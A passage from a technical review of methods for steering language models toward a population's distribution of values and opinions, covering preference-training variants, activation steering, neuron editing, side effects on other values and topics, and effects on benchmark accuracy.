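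Slocum and colleagues reach a similar result by splitting the usual penalty in two. The KL divergence equals a cross-entropy minus an entropy. The cross-entropy, −Σ π(y) ln π₀(y), is high when the model produces responses that the starting model considered unlikely. The entropy, −Σ π(y) ln π(y), is high when the model spreads its probability widely. Ordinary preference training gives both the same weight, 1/β. Soft Preference Learning, the method Slocum and colleagues propose, gives the entropy a weight a and the cross-entropy a weight b. The optimum becomes

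π(y) ∝ π₀(y)^(b/a) × exp(r(y)/a).

Setting a to 1 stops the amplification, because the factor exp(r) restores the odds in the votes. To see why b is kept separate, suppose the starting model gives view A 90%, while the public splits 55/45.

| Entropy weight a | Cross-entropy weight b | Final share for A |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 99% |
| 1 | 1 | 92% |
| 1 | 0.1 | 60% |

Strengthening the whole penalty protects the starting model's own bias. Raising only the entropy weight brings the result much closer to the public.

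The ratio a/b works like a temperature applied to whole responses. Ordinary temperature flattens each token's probabilities separately, so a long answer has many chances to go wrong. Flattening the probabilities of whole responses preserves their order, so the most preferred response remains the most likely.

Slocum and colleagues trained adapters for Mistral-7B-Instruct on a dataset of human preferences, then sampled 16 responses to each of 500 prompts. They paired each of three measures of diversity with each of three measures of quality. Their method gave a better trade-off than DPO with a raised temperature in all nine pairings, and it also beat DPO with more elaborate sampling rules in six of them. They also report better calibration on factual questions.

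They tested political opinions with the 60 statements of the Political Compass, an online quiz, and had GPT-4o mini rate how strongly each of 32 responses agreed. With a/b = 2, the responses to a typical statement varied more than those from ordinary DPO and about as much as those from DPO at a temperature of 1.4. They were also more coherent than the high-temperature DPO responses, which contained strings of broken words and code.

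More varied opinions don't necessarily match the public's, and Slocum and colleagues didn't compare them with a survey. In their theory, a = 1 gives each opinion a share proportional to its support, but quality declined at high settings, and they found that values between ordinary training and a = 1 worked best. Their diversity tests used b = 0.1, so a/b = 2 means a = 0.2. At that setting, if the model starts out evenly split between two opinions, the formula still turns a 55% majority into 73%.

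### Setting a target for each perspective

Both methods take their target from the preference data. If the people who rated responses don't resemble the target population, the model will reproduce the wrong distribution. Dierking and colleagues propose stance-distribution matching, which lets the developer specify the share of each stance separately, for example from a survey.

The method adds another penalty to the usual objective: (1/η) times the KL divergence between the shares of perspectives in the model's responses and the target shares. If ordinary preference training would give perspective s a share p(s), and the target is q(s), the best policy gives it a share proportional to

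p(s)^(1−w) × q(s)^w, where w = β / (β + η).

This is a compromise between the two distributions, and a smaller η moves it toward the target. In the 55/45 example with β = 10 and an even start, ordinary training gives the majority view 88%. With a target of 55%, the new penalty reduces this to 75% at η = 10 and 59% at η = 1. At η = 1, the majority's share never exceeds about 60%, however large β is. The penalty changes only how often each perspective appears. Among responses that express the same perspective, training still favors those with higher rewards.

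One AI judge identifies prompts that involve the chosen dimension, and another places each response on a seven-point scale between that dimension's two ends. The software keeps a running count of recent positions. It raises the reward for responses whose position is rarer than the target and lowers it for those whose position is too common.

In two runs with a Llama 3 8B model, Dierking and colleagues rewarded answers that favored one value while setting a target for views on another. When they rewarded achievement and set a target for authority, the average probability of answers favoring achievement rose from 43% to 97%, and the KL divergence from the authority target fell from 0.58 to 0.24. In the other run, they rewarded enjoyment and set a target for individualism. The divergence from that target fell from 1.12 to 0.67, mostly because the model gave fewer neutral answers. Many questions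 about individualism also involved enjoyment, so the two goals conflicted.

Both runs used invented target distributions, so the method still needs to be tested against a real population. It also counts positions across all the relevant prompts together. A model could therefore meet a 50/50 target by always taking one side on half the questions and the other side on the rest, without reproducing the disagreement on any single question. For survey work, the developer would need to apply the target to each question separately, which requires many more sampled responses. Dierking and colleagues also did not test whether the method preserves steerability, so a developer who uses it may still need recognition training.

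## Steering by changing the model's internal activations

A researcher can also steer a model by changing its activations while it runs. Activations are the numbers that each layer computes for every token and passes to the next layer. In Qwen2.5-7B, each layer passes on 3,584 numbers per token. Activation steering adds a steering vector, which is a list of the same length, to these numbers to shift the model's answers in a chosen direction. The weights stay the same, and the researcher can stop adding the vector at any time. But the method requires access to the model's internals, which commercial interfaces usually don't offer.

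### Building and using a steering vector

The basic recipe has four steps:

1. The researcher collects pairs of texts that describe the same situation but take opposite sides on a value, such as obeying a manager or challenging the manager's decision.
2. The model reads each text, and the software records the activations at one layer.
3. The software subtracts one side's activations from the other's in each pair and averages the differences. Whatever the two texts have in common, such as their topic, mostly cancels out.
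4. As the model generates an answer, the software multiplies this average by a chosen strength and adds it to the same layer's activations.

In symbols,

v = (1/n) Σ (a⁺ − a⁻), summed over the n pairs, and h′ = h + αv.

Here a⁺ and a⁻ are the activations for the two sides of a pair, v is the steering vector, α is the strength, and h and h′ are the activations before and after steering. Suppose a layer had only two activations, and two pairs gave differences of (2, 1) and (4, −1). The steering vector would be their average, (3, 0). At a strength of 0.5, steering would add 1.5 to the first activation and leave the second unchanged. A negative strength pushes the model toward the opposite side.

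Researchers choose the layer and strength by trial and error. Han, Lim and colleagues (2026), in *Dual Mechanisms of Value Expression*, tested layers of Qwen2.5-7B at ten strengths and kept the layer with the largest average effect, which was in the middle of the model. Stronger steering changed the model's stated values more but also lowered its MMLU score, so they used the highest strength that reduced the score by less than five points. Strengths from different studies aren't comparable, because the vectors differ in length and some studies steer several layers at once.

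### Moving a model across a cultural map

The Inglehart–Welzel map places countries on two axes using their average answers to the World Values Survey. One axis runs from traditional to secular values, the other from survival to self-expression values. *Scenario-based Probing and Steering Cultural Values in Large Language Models* (Dang, Kieu and Masud, 2026) used steering vectors to move three small models toward Denmark, India, Mexico and Vietnam on this map.

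Dang and colleagues replaced the survey's questions with 600 dilemmas, half for building the vectors and half for testing. One dilemma asks whether to support a company's plan to replace religious holidays with elective ones. The two texts in each training pair contain the same dilemma followed by different options. Neither text mentions a country, so a vector represents "more secular" rather than "more Danish". The country affects only the vector's strength, which they set to bring the model as close as possible to the country's position on the map. To choose the layers, they steered each one in turn at a strength of 0.2 and kept the four with the strongest and most consistent effects.

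The models' stated values stopped shifting at a steering strength of about 0.5 to 0.6, so a single vector can shift them only so far. Steering along one axis also moved the models along the other. Combining the vector with a system prompt that described the country's average survey answers brought all three models closer to the countries, on average, than the vector or a prompt did alone. For Llama-3.2-3B, prompts alone gave no significant improvement, but the combination gave one for all four countries.

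We can infer little about a model's opinion distribution from its position on the map. Dang and colleagues converted the model's probability of choosing an option into a survey score, so that a 70% chance became 7.3 on a scale from 1 to 10, and compared the score with the country's average answer. But the chance of supporting a holiday policy is a different quantity from the average importance of God in people's lives. When 65 people in Vietnam answered both the survey questions and matching dilemmas, their answers were significantly related for only six of the ten values. An average also doesn't show whether people agree or are split between the two ends of the scale.

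### A model's own values and prompted values

Han and colleagues built two vectors for each of the ten basic human values that the psychologist Shalom Schwartz identified, which include achievement, benevolence and tradition. They used models' responses to 26,334 questions from real users. For the first vector, the model answered without a system prompt, and GPT-4o-mini sorted the responses by whether they expressed the value. The vector is the difference between the two groups' average activations, and Han and colleagues take it to represent the model's own values. For the second, they repeated the procedure with a system prompt telling the model to prioritize the value.

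They tested the vectors on the Portrait Values Questionnaire, which describes people and asks how similar each one is to the respondent, on a six-point scale. They also let the model answer in its own words and had GPT-4o score the answers from 0 to 10. To see what each vector contributes beyond what the two have in common, they removed the overlap by subtracting from one vector, v, its projection onto the other, w:

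v − ((v · w) / (w · w)) w.

The table shows the average increase in Qwen2.5-7B's scores for the ten values.

| Vector | Questionnaire, English | Questionnaire, five languages | Free text, English |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own values | +1.86 | +1.74 | +1.03 |
| Prompted values | +2.44 | +2.21 | +1.12 |
| Own values, overlap removed | +0.23 | +0.47 | +0.57 |
| Prompted values, overlap removed | +1.31 | +1.62 | +0.52 |

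Vectors built from English text also worked in Chinese, Spanish, French and Korean, so they represent more than English vocabulary. The prompted vectors had a larger effect on the questionnaire, and this difference grew once the overlap was removed. The two kinds differed little in free text.

Subtracting the own-value vector from the prompted one gave similar directions for all ten values, so the extra component in the prompted vectors seems to have little to do with any particular value. Han and colleagues interpret this shared direction as a tendency to follow instructions, and adding it made models comply with harmful requests. This gives developers some reason to prefer own-value vectors for changing a model's defaults. The prompted vectors also produced slightly less varied text, with more obvious keywords such as "achievement" and "goals".

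The questionnaire probably overstates how much steering changes a model's ordinary writing. The prompted vectors raised questionnaire scores by about half of the available range, compared with about a tenth for free text. Han and colleagues also used the questionnaire to choose which layer to steer, although the vectors did have an effect on separate tests with dilemmas and realistic conversations.

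On all these tests, a model scores higher the more strongly it expresses a value. Matching a population would mean stopping at its average score and reproducing the differences between its members. Questionnaire scores rose roughly in proportion to steering strength, so steering to a particular average may be possible, but Han and colleagues didn't try this.

### Vectors, prompts and adapters compared

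In *Personalized Alignment of Language Models with Human Value Profiles*, Poole and Jahanbakhsh (2026) compared steering vectors with prompts and adapters for matching a model to individuals' values rather than a population's. From 959 Americans who had completed the Portrait Values Questionnaire, they chose 152 with very different priorities across 19 values. They then had Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct give each person advice on dilemmas in which values conflict.

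An AI classifier scored each value's relevance to the dilemma as 0, 0.5 or 1. The software multiplied this score by how far above or below their own average the person had rated the value, then selected the two values with the highest products. For example, if someone rated security 0.9 above their average and achievement 1.2 above, and the relevance scores were 1 for security and 0.5 for achievement, security (0.9) would rank ahead of achievement (0.6).

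The steering condition added the two values' vectors together at a fixed strength. The adapter condition used a separate adapter for each value, trained with DPO. The targeted prompt named the two values and up to two relevant values that mattered less to the person. An AI rater scored the values expressed in each response. The rank correlation in the table measures how well the order of those values matched the person's own priorities, where 1 is a perfect match. A second AI rater scored the logic of the advice from 1 to 5.

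| Method | Rank correlation | Logic |
|---|---|---|
| No personalization | 0.131 | 4.00 |
| Prompt with demographics | 0.133 | 3.95 |
| Prompt with all 19 values | 0.292 | 3.64 |
| Steering vectors | 0.336 | 3.46 |
| Targeted prompt | 0.372 | 3.81 |
| Adapters | 0.377 | 3.70 |
| Steering vectors and targeted prompt | 0.478 | 3.16 |
| Adapters and targeted prompt | 0.522 | 3.41 |

Steering vectors alone did worse than the targeted prompt on both measures, so these results give no reason to replace a good prompt with them. They were more useful when added to the prompt, as in Dang and colleagues' study, though adding the adapters worked better. The adapters had a slight advantage in this comparison because they learned from full-length advice, while the vectors came from short responses. The demographic prompt, which gave the person's age, gender, ethnicity and politics, made almost no difference.

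It is unclear how much users would notice these improvements. When 51 people read responses with and without the targeted prompt, they rated the two targeted values only 0.19 points higher, on a six-point scale, in the responses with the prompt. In another check, people rated the logic of responses from the adapters and prompt at 3.88, well above the AI judge's 3.41 for the same responses. The AI judge may also have scored responses from steering vectors too low, but neither check included them.

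Every method worked least well for people who put self-enhancement values such as power and achievement first. Poole and Jahanbakhsh suggest that these priorities conflict with the model's cautious and prosocial defaults. If so, groups where these priorities are common would also be harder to match.

### Editing selected neurons

A steering vector can change every activation in a layer. *Controllable Value Alignment in Large Language Models through Neuron-Level Editing* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) introduced NeVA, a three-stage method that changes only a small share of the model's neurons, partly to avoid strengthening values other than the target. Each neuron adds its own fixed vector to the layer's activations, in proportion to how active the neuron is.

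The first stage trains a probe, a simple classifier that estimates from a layer's activations h whether a text expresses the value:

P = 1 / (1 + exp(−(w · h + b))).

w gives the direction the activations change as the value becomes more apparent. Yang and colleagues trained a probe for each value and layer on 70 of a set of 100 text pairs, and discarded probes with an accuracy of 95% or less on the other 30. In Llama-3-8B, they edited only layers 11 to 26. Probes were less accurate in the early layers, and editing the last layers often made the text less fluent.

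The second stage finds the relevant neurons by computing the cosine similarity s between each neuron's vector and w. The similarity is 1 if the two vectors point in the same direction and −1 if they point in opposite directions. The neurons with the largest similarities, positive or negative, are kept, typically 3% of those in each layer.

In the third stage, the software edits these neurons as the model writes. It replaces a neuron's activation m with

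m′ = m × (1 + sign(m) × sign(s) × β),

where β is the strength. With β = 0.9, an aligned neuron's activation rises from 2 to 3.8, while an opposed neuron's falls from 2 to 0.2. Activations can also be negative, which reverses a neuron's effect. In that case, an aligned neuron at −2 moves to −0.2 and an opposed one moves to −3.8. The rule is equivalent to m′ = m + β × |m| × sign(s), so every selected neuron moves in the direction that favors the value, and more active neurons move further.

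Yang and colleagues tested each of Schwartz's ten values with 100 questions, such as whether someone should work toward becoming a partner at her firm or change to a career that excites her. GPT-4.1 mini judged whether the answers prioritized the target value. NeVA, which edits selected neurons, had the highest success rate for all ten values, ahead of supervised fine-tuning and two steering-vector methods. One of those methods, ConVA, adds a vector with a strength computed for each prompt. For achievement, the success rate was 6% for the original Llama-3-8B, 28% for ConVA and 52% for NeVA. Editing the same number of random neurons had little effect.

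Stronger editing raised the success rate further. For achievement, the success rate rose from 36% at β = 0.6 to 61% at β = 1. Selecting 5% of neurons instead of 3% raised the rate from 52% to 64%, but the share of fluent answers fell from 98% to 93%.

Yang and colleagues told the judge to fail any answer that showed an intention of weighing pros and cons, so only one-sided answers count as successes. A rise from 6% to 52% therefore means that many answers that had been balanced or had favored another choice now favored achievement. This shows that NeVA can change a model's priorities, but a model that always took the same side would score 100% however divided the public was.

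### Why one fixed shift struggles to match a population

None of these studies compared a steered model's answer distribution with a population's question by question. There is reason to expect a poor match if a researcher uses the same vector at the same strength on every question.

Suppose 60% of people choose the traditional option on one question and 85% on another, while the model starts at 50% on both. For simplicity, assume that steering changes the gap between the two options' scores by the same amount on every question. To give an option probability p, the gap has to be ln(p / (1 − p)), which is 0.41 for the first question and 1.73 for the second. The midpoint, 1.07, gives the traditional option about 74% on both, which is 14 points too high on the first question and 11 points too low on the second. Changing the strength within the range that gives results between 60% and 85% only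 moves error from one question to the other, because the two errors always add up to 25 points.

A fixed shift works if the model is off by the same amount on every question. A model that started at 36% and 68% would need a shift of about 1 on both. But a fixed shift can't correct overconfidence. If the model gives the traditional option 99% on one question and 1% on another, while the public is at 60% and 40%, the model has to move down on the first and up on the second.

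In practice, the shift varies from question to question because the layers after the steered one respond to each question's text. Dang and colleagues found that the same vector moved Qwen-3-4B in opposite directions on workplace and legal dilemmas. But nothing makes this variation match the population's answers.

Dao-Sy and colleagues used dilemmas about self-driving cars to test fixed shifts as alternatives to DISCA, their method for combining personas. They built one steering vector per country from contrasting prompts, such as one that tells the model to answer as someone from the country who holds a certain value and one that tells it to answer as someone with the opposite values. They added each vector to one layer of Phi-4 at a single strength. They also tried adding a fixed amount to the answer scores for each country. The table shows the average distance from people's preferences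 in 20 countries.

| Method | Distance |
|---|---|
| No steering | 0.454 |
| Fixed change to the scores | 0.439 |
| Steering vector | 0.430 |
| No steering, score gaps divided by 8 | 0.381 |
| Average of four personas on each question | 0.378 |
| DISCA | 0.346 |

The steering vector reduced the distance by only 5%, while averaging the personas separately for each question reduced it by 17%. This is consistent with the problem in the example but doesn't prove that a fixed shift was the cause. Dao-Sy and colleagues say a more thorough search for a vector might have done better. Dividing the score gaps by 8, which makes the answers less extreme without using information about the country, worked almost as well as averaging the personas. Eight was the best of the few divisors they tried for Phi-4, and they could identify it only by checking the results against people's preferences. DISCA's lower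 score isn't clear evidence for adjusting each question either, because much of its gain comes from a running average across questions.

Using a separate shift for each question, 0.41 for the first and 1.73 for the second, would remove the error in the example. Calculating those shifts requires the survey results, so for a new question the researcher would have to predict the shift from its wording, using other questions the population has answered. Existing methods adapt to the prompt in more limited ways. Poole and Jahanbakhsh choose different vectors for each dilemma but keep the strength fixed, and NeVA's changes depend on how active the neurons are. Neither method uses a population's answer shares to decide how far to move the model. Fine-tuning on survey distributions does, because it fits the model to those shares and can change its answers by a different amount for each question.

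A researcher with some survey data can check in advance whether a fixed vector is likely to be enough by calculating the shift each question needs. One vector may work if the shifts are similar, but no single steering strength will fit every question if they vary widely or have opposite signs.

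## How the change spreads to conduct, other values and other topics

Steering a model on survey questions can change more than its answers to those questions. A developer who gives a model a country's values usually wants to change its advice and decisions too, but may not want to change its views on unrelated subjects.

### From questionnaire answers to conduct

In *Survey-to-Behavior*, Nie, Mai and colleagues (2025) tested whether training a model on a value questionnaire changes its behavior elsewhere. They used 594 statements expressing 20 values, such as a belief in open and honest communication. Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen3 8B and Falcon3 7B first rated how much each statement motivates their actions, from 1 to 6. The researchers then trained an adapter for one value at a time, using data that gave that value's statements a low rating, such as 1, and kept the model's original ratings for the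 other 19. For comparison, they also trained each model on its original ratings alone.

On new statements, the target value's rating fell by an average of 2.0 points for Llama, 2.2 for Qwen and 1.9 for Falcon. The other values moved by only 0.1 to 0.2 points.

The next test used posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. In one post, someone who has just got out of debt refuses to lend a friend a large sum. A model that gives less weight to personal security should be more likely to blame the writer. GPT-4o labeled each post with the value most at stake, the verdict to expect from someone who holds that value strongly, and the verdict to expect from someone who holds it weakly.

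Verdict probabilities moved in the expected direction by 11.4 points for Qwen, 2.9 for Llama and 0.9 for Falcon. This measure counts most of the movement twice, as a loss for one verdict and a gain for another, so a shift of about 6 points could produce Qwen's 11.4.

The results also varied widely by value. Qwen's score was 34.4 points for personal security but −7.2 for interpersonal conformity. Falcon's rating of personal security fell by 2.2 points on the questionnaire, yet its verdicts moved 6.4 points the wrong way. Nie and colleagues trace some of the failures to a mismatch between the statements and the posts. The conformity statements were about politeness, such as saying please and thank you, while the posts were about boundaries and difficult relationships. For dependability, both dealt with keeping promises and supporting friends, and all three models moved in the expected direction.

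A third test used MACHIAVELLI, a set of 134 text-based games that record how often a player seeks power, harms others or breaks moral rules. Nie and colleagues trained the models on a profile with low ratings for power and higher ratings for concern for others. In the table, a player who chooses at random scores 100, and each cell gives the score without the profile, then the score with it.

| | Power-seeking | Harm to others | Moral violations |
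|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 8B | 128 → 102 | 194 → 102 | 97 → 97 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 94 → 97 | 96 → 98 | 89 → 93 |
| Falcon3 7B | 94 → 94 | 95 → 96 | 87 → 85 |

Qwen changed a great deal, but only to about the level of random play. Llama moved slightly in the wrong direction on all three measures. Another profile, meant to reduce moral violations, instead raised Llama's violation score from 89 to 92.

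Training on questionnaires can therefore change conduct, but a good questionnaire result doesn't show that it has. Lowering a value to the bottom of the scale is also a much larger change than the usual difference between real populations, so steering toward a real population would probably affect conduct less.

### Choosing a cultural answer and producing one

Advice is harder to steer than multiple-choice answers because the model has to come up with the right behavior itself. *The Culture Within* (Arif, Danisman et al., 2026) compared the two using 9,261 situations from 75 countries. In one situation, a colleague in Thailand has presented a plan with several errors. According to the study's reference source, people in Thailand generally avoid direct criticism, so the right answer is to point out the errors indirectly. The models either chose between two responses or gave advice in their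 own words. Two AI judges compared the advice with the documented custom.

When the prompt named the country, the models chose the right response from two options 76% to 87% of the time but produced it only 58% to 75% of the time. Some of this gap is expected, because choosing at random between two options is right half the time. If a model can identify the right response in a share k of cases and chooses at random in the rest, its accuracy is k + (1 − k)/2, so k = 2 × accuracy − 1. The table applies this correction to two kinds of prompt.

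| Prompt | Model | Chose it | Chose it, corrected for guessing | Produced it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Country named | Llama-3.1-8B | 75.6% | 51.2% | 58.2% |
| Country named | Gemma-3-12B | 83.7% | 67.4% | 63.2% |
| Country named | Qwen-3.5-27B | 87.3% | 74.6% | 74.5% |
| Value stated | Llama-3.1-8B | 81.6% | 63.2% | 64.3% |
| Value stated | Gemma-3-12B | 94.1% | 88.2% | 60.8% |
| Value stated | Qwen-3.5-27B | 93.4% | 86.8% | 75.1% |

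When the country is named, guessing could account for nearly all of the gap. When only a relevant value is stated, such as the importance of not offending others, a large gap remains for Gemma and Qwen. These models could identify the response that fitted the value but often didn't give that advice unprompted. Some of the remaining failures may be near misses, because the judges could also rate a response "partially aligned", which doesn't count as success here.

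Arif and colleagues found that giving models both a value and a country matched their advice to local customs better than giving either alone. Without cultural information, the models' advice matched customs in five English-speaking countries 22 to 26 points more often than customs elsewhere. Naming the country reduced this difference to between 7 and 9 points.

A false claim in the prompt can also override what a model learned in training. When the prompt named the country but stated the opposite of its custom, only 16% to 43% of the advice matched the real custom. Fine-tuning on examples of such false claims raised that share to between 85% and 93%, even for countries that weren't in the fine-tuning data.

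### Why other values move

Schwartz arranged his ten basic values in a ring. Neighboring values have similar motivations, so people who care about one tend to care about the other, while values on opposite sides conflict. Achievement and power are neighbors because both concern personal success and status. They are opposite benevolence and universalism, which concern the welfare of others. Tradition, conformity and security are also neighbors, and they are opposite stimulation and self-direction.

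A model that has learned these patterns from human writing will probably reproduce some of them when its values change. Steering it toward achievement is likely to make it value power more as well, even if nobody intended this.

Yang and colleagues, who developed the neuron-editing method NeVA, call an unintended increase in a non-target value "value leakage". They measure it as a fraction of the increase that steering directly toward that value produces. For example, if answers favor power 10% of the time in the original model, 30% after steering toward achievement and 60% after steering toward power, the leakage ratio from achievement to power is (30 − 10)/(60 − 10), or 0.4.

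Across all pairs of different values, the ratio averaged 0.40 for NeVA and 0.67 for the steering-vector method ConVA. NeVA's leakage was also more concentrated among related values. But the comparison may exaggerate NeVA's advantage, because the ratio divides by each method's own gain from direct steering. ConVA barely increased some values, such as power and conformity, when it targeted them, and these small gains make its ratio larger.

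Leakage also counts only increases. If steering toward achievement made a model much less benevolent, the ratio would be zero for that pair.

### The Value Alignment Tax

Chen and Shen (2026), in *Value Alignment Tax*, proposed a measure that counts movement in both directions. They had a model write 264 everyday scenes set in 12 countries. For each scene and each of 56 values, such as wealth or politeness, the model wrote one action that expresses the value and one that suppresses it. Four models rated these actions on a five-point scale before and after steering. Chen and Shen then grouped the 56 values into Schwartz's ten and recorded how much each of the ten changed in each sample.

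The tax depends on whether these changes occur together. Chen and Shen calculated the rank correlation between the changes in every pair of values, which gives a table R with ten rows and ten columns. The score for the whole system is

nVAT = ‖R‖ / √10,

where ‖R‖ is the Frobenius norm, which Libovický's self-correlation distance also uses.

The goal was to strengthen security and weaken power, stimulation and hedonism. All four models received prompts with two, four or eight examples. Only the smallest, Qwen3-4B, also went through supervised fine-tuning and DPO.

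With prompting, the gain on the target value ranged from −0.18 to 0.83 (a negative gain means failure), while the tax stayed between 0.09 and 0.15. Eight examples against hedonism produced a gain of 0.83 in Gemini-2.5-Flash-Lite and 0.06 in GPT-4o-mini, with a tax of 0.13 for both. The differences in tax are small, and much of the variation is between models, although Chen and Shen emphasize cases where similar gains came with different taxes. The table shows the average results for fine-tuning and DPO.

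| Target | Fine-tuning, gain | Fine-tuning, tax | DPO, gain | DPO, tax |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Less power | −0.01 | 0.118 | 0.09 | 0.135 |
| More security | −0.12 | 0.101 | −0.15 | 0.121 |
| Less stimulation | 0.25 | 0.110 | 0.08 | 0.111 |
| Less hedonism | 0.07 | 0.122 | 0.09 | 0.121 |

These averages give little support to Chen and Shen's conclusion that DPO achieves its gains at a higher tax than fine-tuning. DPO's tax was clearly higher only for power and security. For power, fine-tuning achieved no gain on average, and for security, both methods moved the model in the wrong direction.

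#### A problem with the scores

The reported scores, which are near 0.1, can't come from the formula as printed. Each value's changes correlate perfectly with themselves, so the ten diagonal entries of R are all 1. Their squares add up to 10, so ‖R‖ is at least √10 and the score is at least 1. Chen and Shen print the same formula and prompting scores in the conference version, so it doesn't resolve the discrepancy.

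The charts of R omit the diagonal, so the calculation may omit it too. In that case, a score of 0.12 means the squares of the 90 off-diagonal entries add up to 0.12² × 10 = 0.144, so a typical correlation is only 0.04.

Chen and Shen also describe the score as the average strength of the links between values, so 0.12 could instead be the size of a typical correlation. Whether that is more than chance depends on the number of samples. The test set covers about 80 scenes, and if each counts as one sample, unrelated changes would produce correlations of about 0.11. The paper's robustness checks don't include a comparison with unrelated changes. On either reading, the scores are weak evidence that steering one value changes the others.

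The score can also miss a large side effect. If steering toward security reduced benevolence by the same amount in every scene, that change wouldn't vary, so it couldn't correlate with anything. Chen and Shen also define a measure that would detect this, the average change in each non-target value divided by the gain on the target. This measure is also closer to what a developer needs to know.

#### When movement is a cost

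Chen and Shen count all coordinated change as a tax, whether or not it is desirable, because it makes an intervention less precise. That is reasonable if the aim is to change only one value, but not if the aim is to match a population, whose values are related to each other. A model whose values all moved independently would have no tax, but its answers wouldn't fit together as people's do. Libovický's self-correlation distance detects this fault.

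Suppose a population scores 4.5 on tradition, 4.2 on conformity and 3.8 on benevolence, while the model starts at 3.5, 3.6 and 3.8. Steering toward tradition moves the model to 4.4, 4.1 and 3.2. The rise in conformity is an untargeted benefit because it brings the model closer to the population. Only the fall in benevolence, which moves the model further away, is a collateral loss. Developers can tell these effects apart only if they have survey data on the values they didn't target.

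Some of the spread is also avoidable. In Nie and colleagues' experiment, questionnaire scores for the other 19 values barely changed, probably because the training data included those values with their original ratings.

### From economics to crime and taste

The effects can spread to entirely different topics. Graham, Stevinson and Barsheshat (2026), in *Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology*, fine-tuned three copies of GPT-4.1 on answers to 200 economics questions, such as what determines the best tax base. They trained one copy on right-leaning answers, one on left-leaning answers and one on balanced answers. All the answers were in dry academic prose and avoided parties, politicians and culture-war topics.

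Graham and colleagues then asked about ten other topics. GPT-4.1 scored the answers from 0 (right-leaning) to 1 (left-leaning), and three other AI judges gave very similar results. For comparison, the researchers put five of the training examples in the original model's prompt and told it to keep the same perspective on all topics. The table shows changes from the original model, where negative numbers mean a shift to the right.

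| Topic | Trained on right-leaning answers | Trained on balanced answers | Trained on left-leaning answers | Prompted with right-leaning answers | Prompted with left-leaning answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Criminal justice | −0.32 | −0.11 | +0.20 | +0.11 | +0.19 |
| Environment | −0.25 | −0.10 | +0.17 | −0.11 | +0.15 |
| Health | −0.17 | −0.05 | +0.23 | +0.02 | +0.19 |
| Cultural taste | −0.13 | −0.02 | +0.20 | −0.04 | +0.15 |
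| Average of ten topics | −0.20 | −0.05 | +0.20 | −0.01 | +0.15 |

The two slanted models moved by −0.26 and +0.24 on new economics questions, which means much of the effect carried over to topics that weren't in the training data. Answers to neutral questions about hobbies and practical skills moved by at most 0.05.

Graham and colleagues call this ideological generalization. They suggest, but haven't tested directly, that the model infers what kind of person would give the training answers and then responds as that person on other topics. The effect also appeared when the training data wasn't about economics or didn't come from a model. Training on a hundred short answers expressing a preference for country music over genres such as hip-hop moved the model's views on criminal justice by −0.30. Published questions and answers from think tanks had a smaller effect, averaging −0.07 for right-leaning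 organizations and +0.11 for left-leaning ones.

#### The balanced control and the prompting comparison

Balanced training moved GPT-4.1 slightly to the right on all ten topics. Graham and colleagues suggest that balanced economics has right-leaning implications compared with the model's usual views. Alternatively, the model may have learned to give balanced answers. Its average score started at about 0.58, so a shift of −0.05 brought it closer to the neutral 0.5.

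The control matters more for Gemma-3 12B, the second model tested. Training on balanced answers moved it further right (−0.06) than training on right-leaning ones did (−0.04), so the slant of the training data can't explain the shift on that test. When Gemma had to choose between two options, however, right-leaning training reduced the share of left-leaning choices more, from 39% to 21%, while balanced training reduced it to 32%.

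Graham and colleagues recommend prompting with a few training examples as an easy way to preview what fine-tuning will do. This worked for the left-leaning data. With the right-leaning data, prompting reproduced most of the shift on economics but almost none of the average shift on other topics, and it moved answers about criminal justice to the left. Training may therefore be unsafe even when prompting shows no change.

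#### Mixing in generic data

Adding unrelated data is a common way to keep fine-tuning from changing a model too much. Graham and colleagues mixed the 200 economics answers with 200 ordinary assistant answers on subjects such as programming and productivity. This cut the average left shift from 0.20 to 0.10, but the shift remained statistically significant on all ten topics. The right shift fell from 0.20 to 0.02 and was significant only on environment and science. Graham and colleagues attribute the difference to GPT-4.1's existing lean to the left, which the right-leaning data had to overcome.

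Generic answers contain no opinions, so they give the model little information about which of its views should stay the same. Opinion questions on other topics might work better, as the other 19 values did on Nie and colleagues' questionnaire, but Graham and colleagues didn't test them.

### Steering on a narrow set of survey questions

Training a model on a country's answers about taxes and welfare may also change the model's answers about crime, religion and the environment. This spread makes steering useful, since a model that learned nothing beyond its training questions couldn't predict answers to new ones. But it causes errors when the population combines views differently from the people described in the model's pretraining text. Suppose a country's residents favor a large welfare state but also strict policing and traditional families. Training on the welfare questions alone could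 shift the model's answers on policing and family life to the left, away from the residents' views.

An overall match score may not show that training on one topic has changed a model's answers on others. Graham and colleagues also used OpinionQA's survey questions to measure their models' alignment with the American public, where 1 is a perfect match. Alignment rose from 0.688 to 0.708 after right-leaning economics training. Alignment with Republicans rose from 0.662 to 0.703, while alignment with Democrats hardly changed. A developer who saw only the overall increase wouldn't know that the economics training had changed the model's responses on subjects such as guns and family life.

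The effect may be smaller with the survey methods described earlier. Graham and colleagues trained on full written answers that all leaned the same way, with no group named in the prompt. SubPOP's training data names each group and contains its full distribution of answers, so the model could learn to associate the opinions with that group. That should reduce the change in its answers when no group is named, but the model could still rely on a stereotype to predict a named group's views on untrained topics. Training on more topics leaves fewer to predict this way, and comparing the model's answers with the group's on topics left out of training shows whether its predictions are accurate.

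## Effects on reasoning and factual accuracy

Steering usually lowers a model's scores on tests of knowledge and reasoning by a few points, but individual results range from gains of more than ten points to losses of more than ten. Very few researchers have trained a model on survey answers and then given it exam questions. Most of the evidence comes from models steered toward particular values or given personas, so it shows the effects these techniques can have but doesn't measure the effect of learning a population's answers.

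### Adapters for ten cultures

Adilazuarda, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *From Surveys to Narratives*, trained adapters on the World Values Survey for ten cultures, which they defined by language and place. The Spanish adapter used answers from Argentina and Mexico, and the Portuguese one used answers from Brazil. They trained each adapter to match its culture's average opinion rather than its full distribution of answers. They tested Llama-3.1-8B with each adapter on MMLU, whose questions should have the same answers in every culture.

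They scored the results with F1, which combines precision and recall for each answer letter. For the letter A, precision is the share of the model's "A" answers that are right, and recall is the share of questions whose answer is A that the model gets right. F1 is 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), shown here on a scale from 0 to 100.

| MMLU score (F1) | Base model | Instruct model |
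|---|---|---|
| No survey training | 35.05 | 45.38 |
| Average of ten adapters | 33.57 | 42.78 |
| Lowest adapter | 19.74 (Turkish) | 40.11 (Portuguese) |
| Highest adapter | 48.67 (Bengali) | 46.05 (Greek) |

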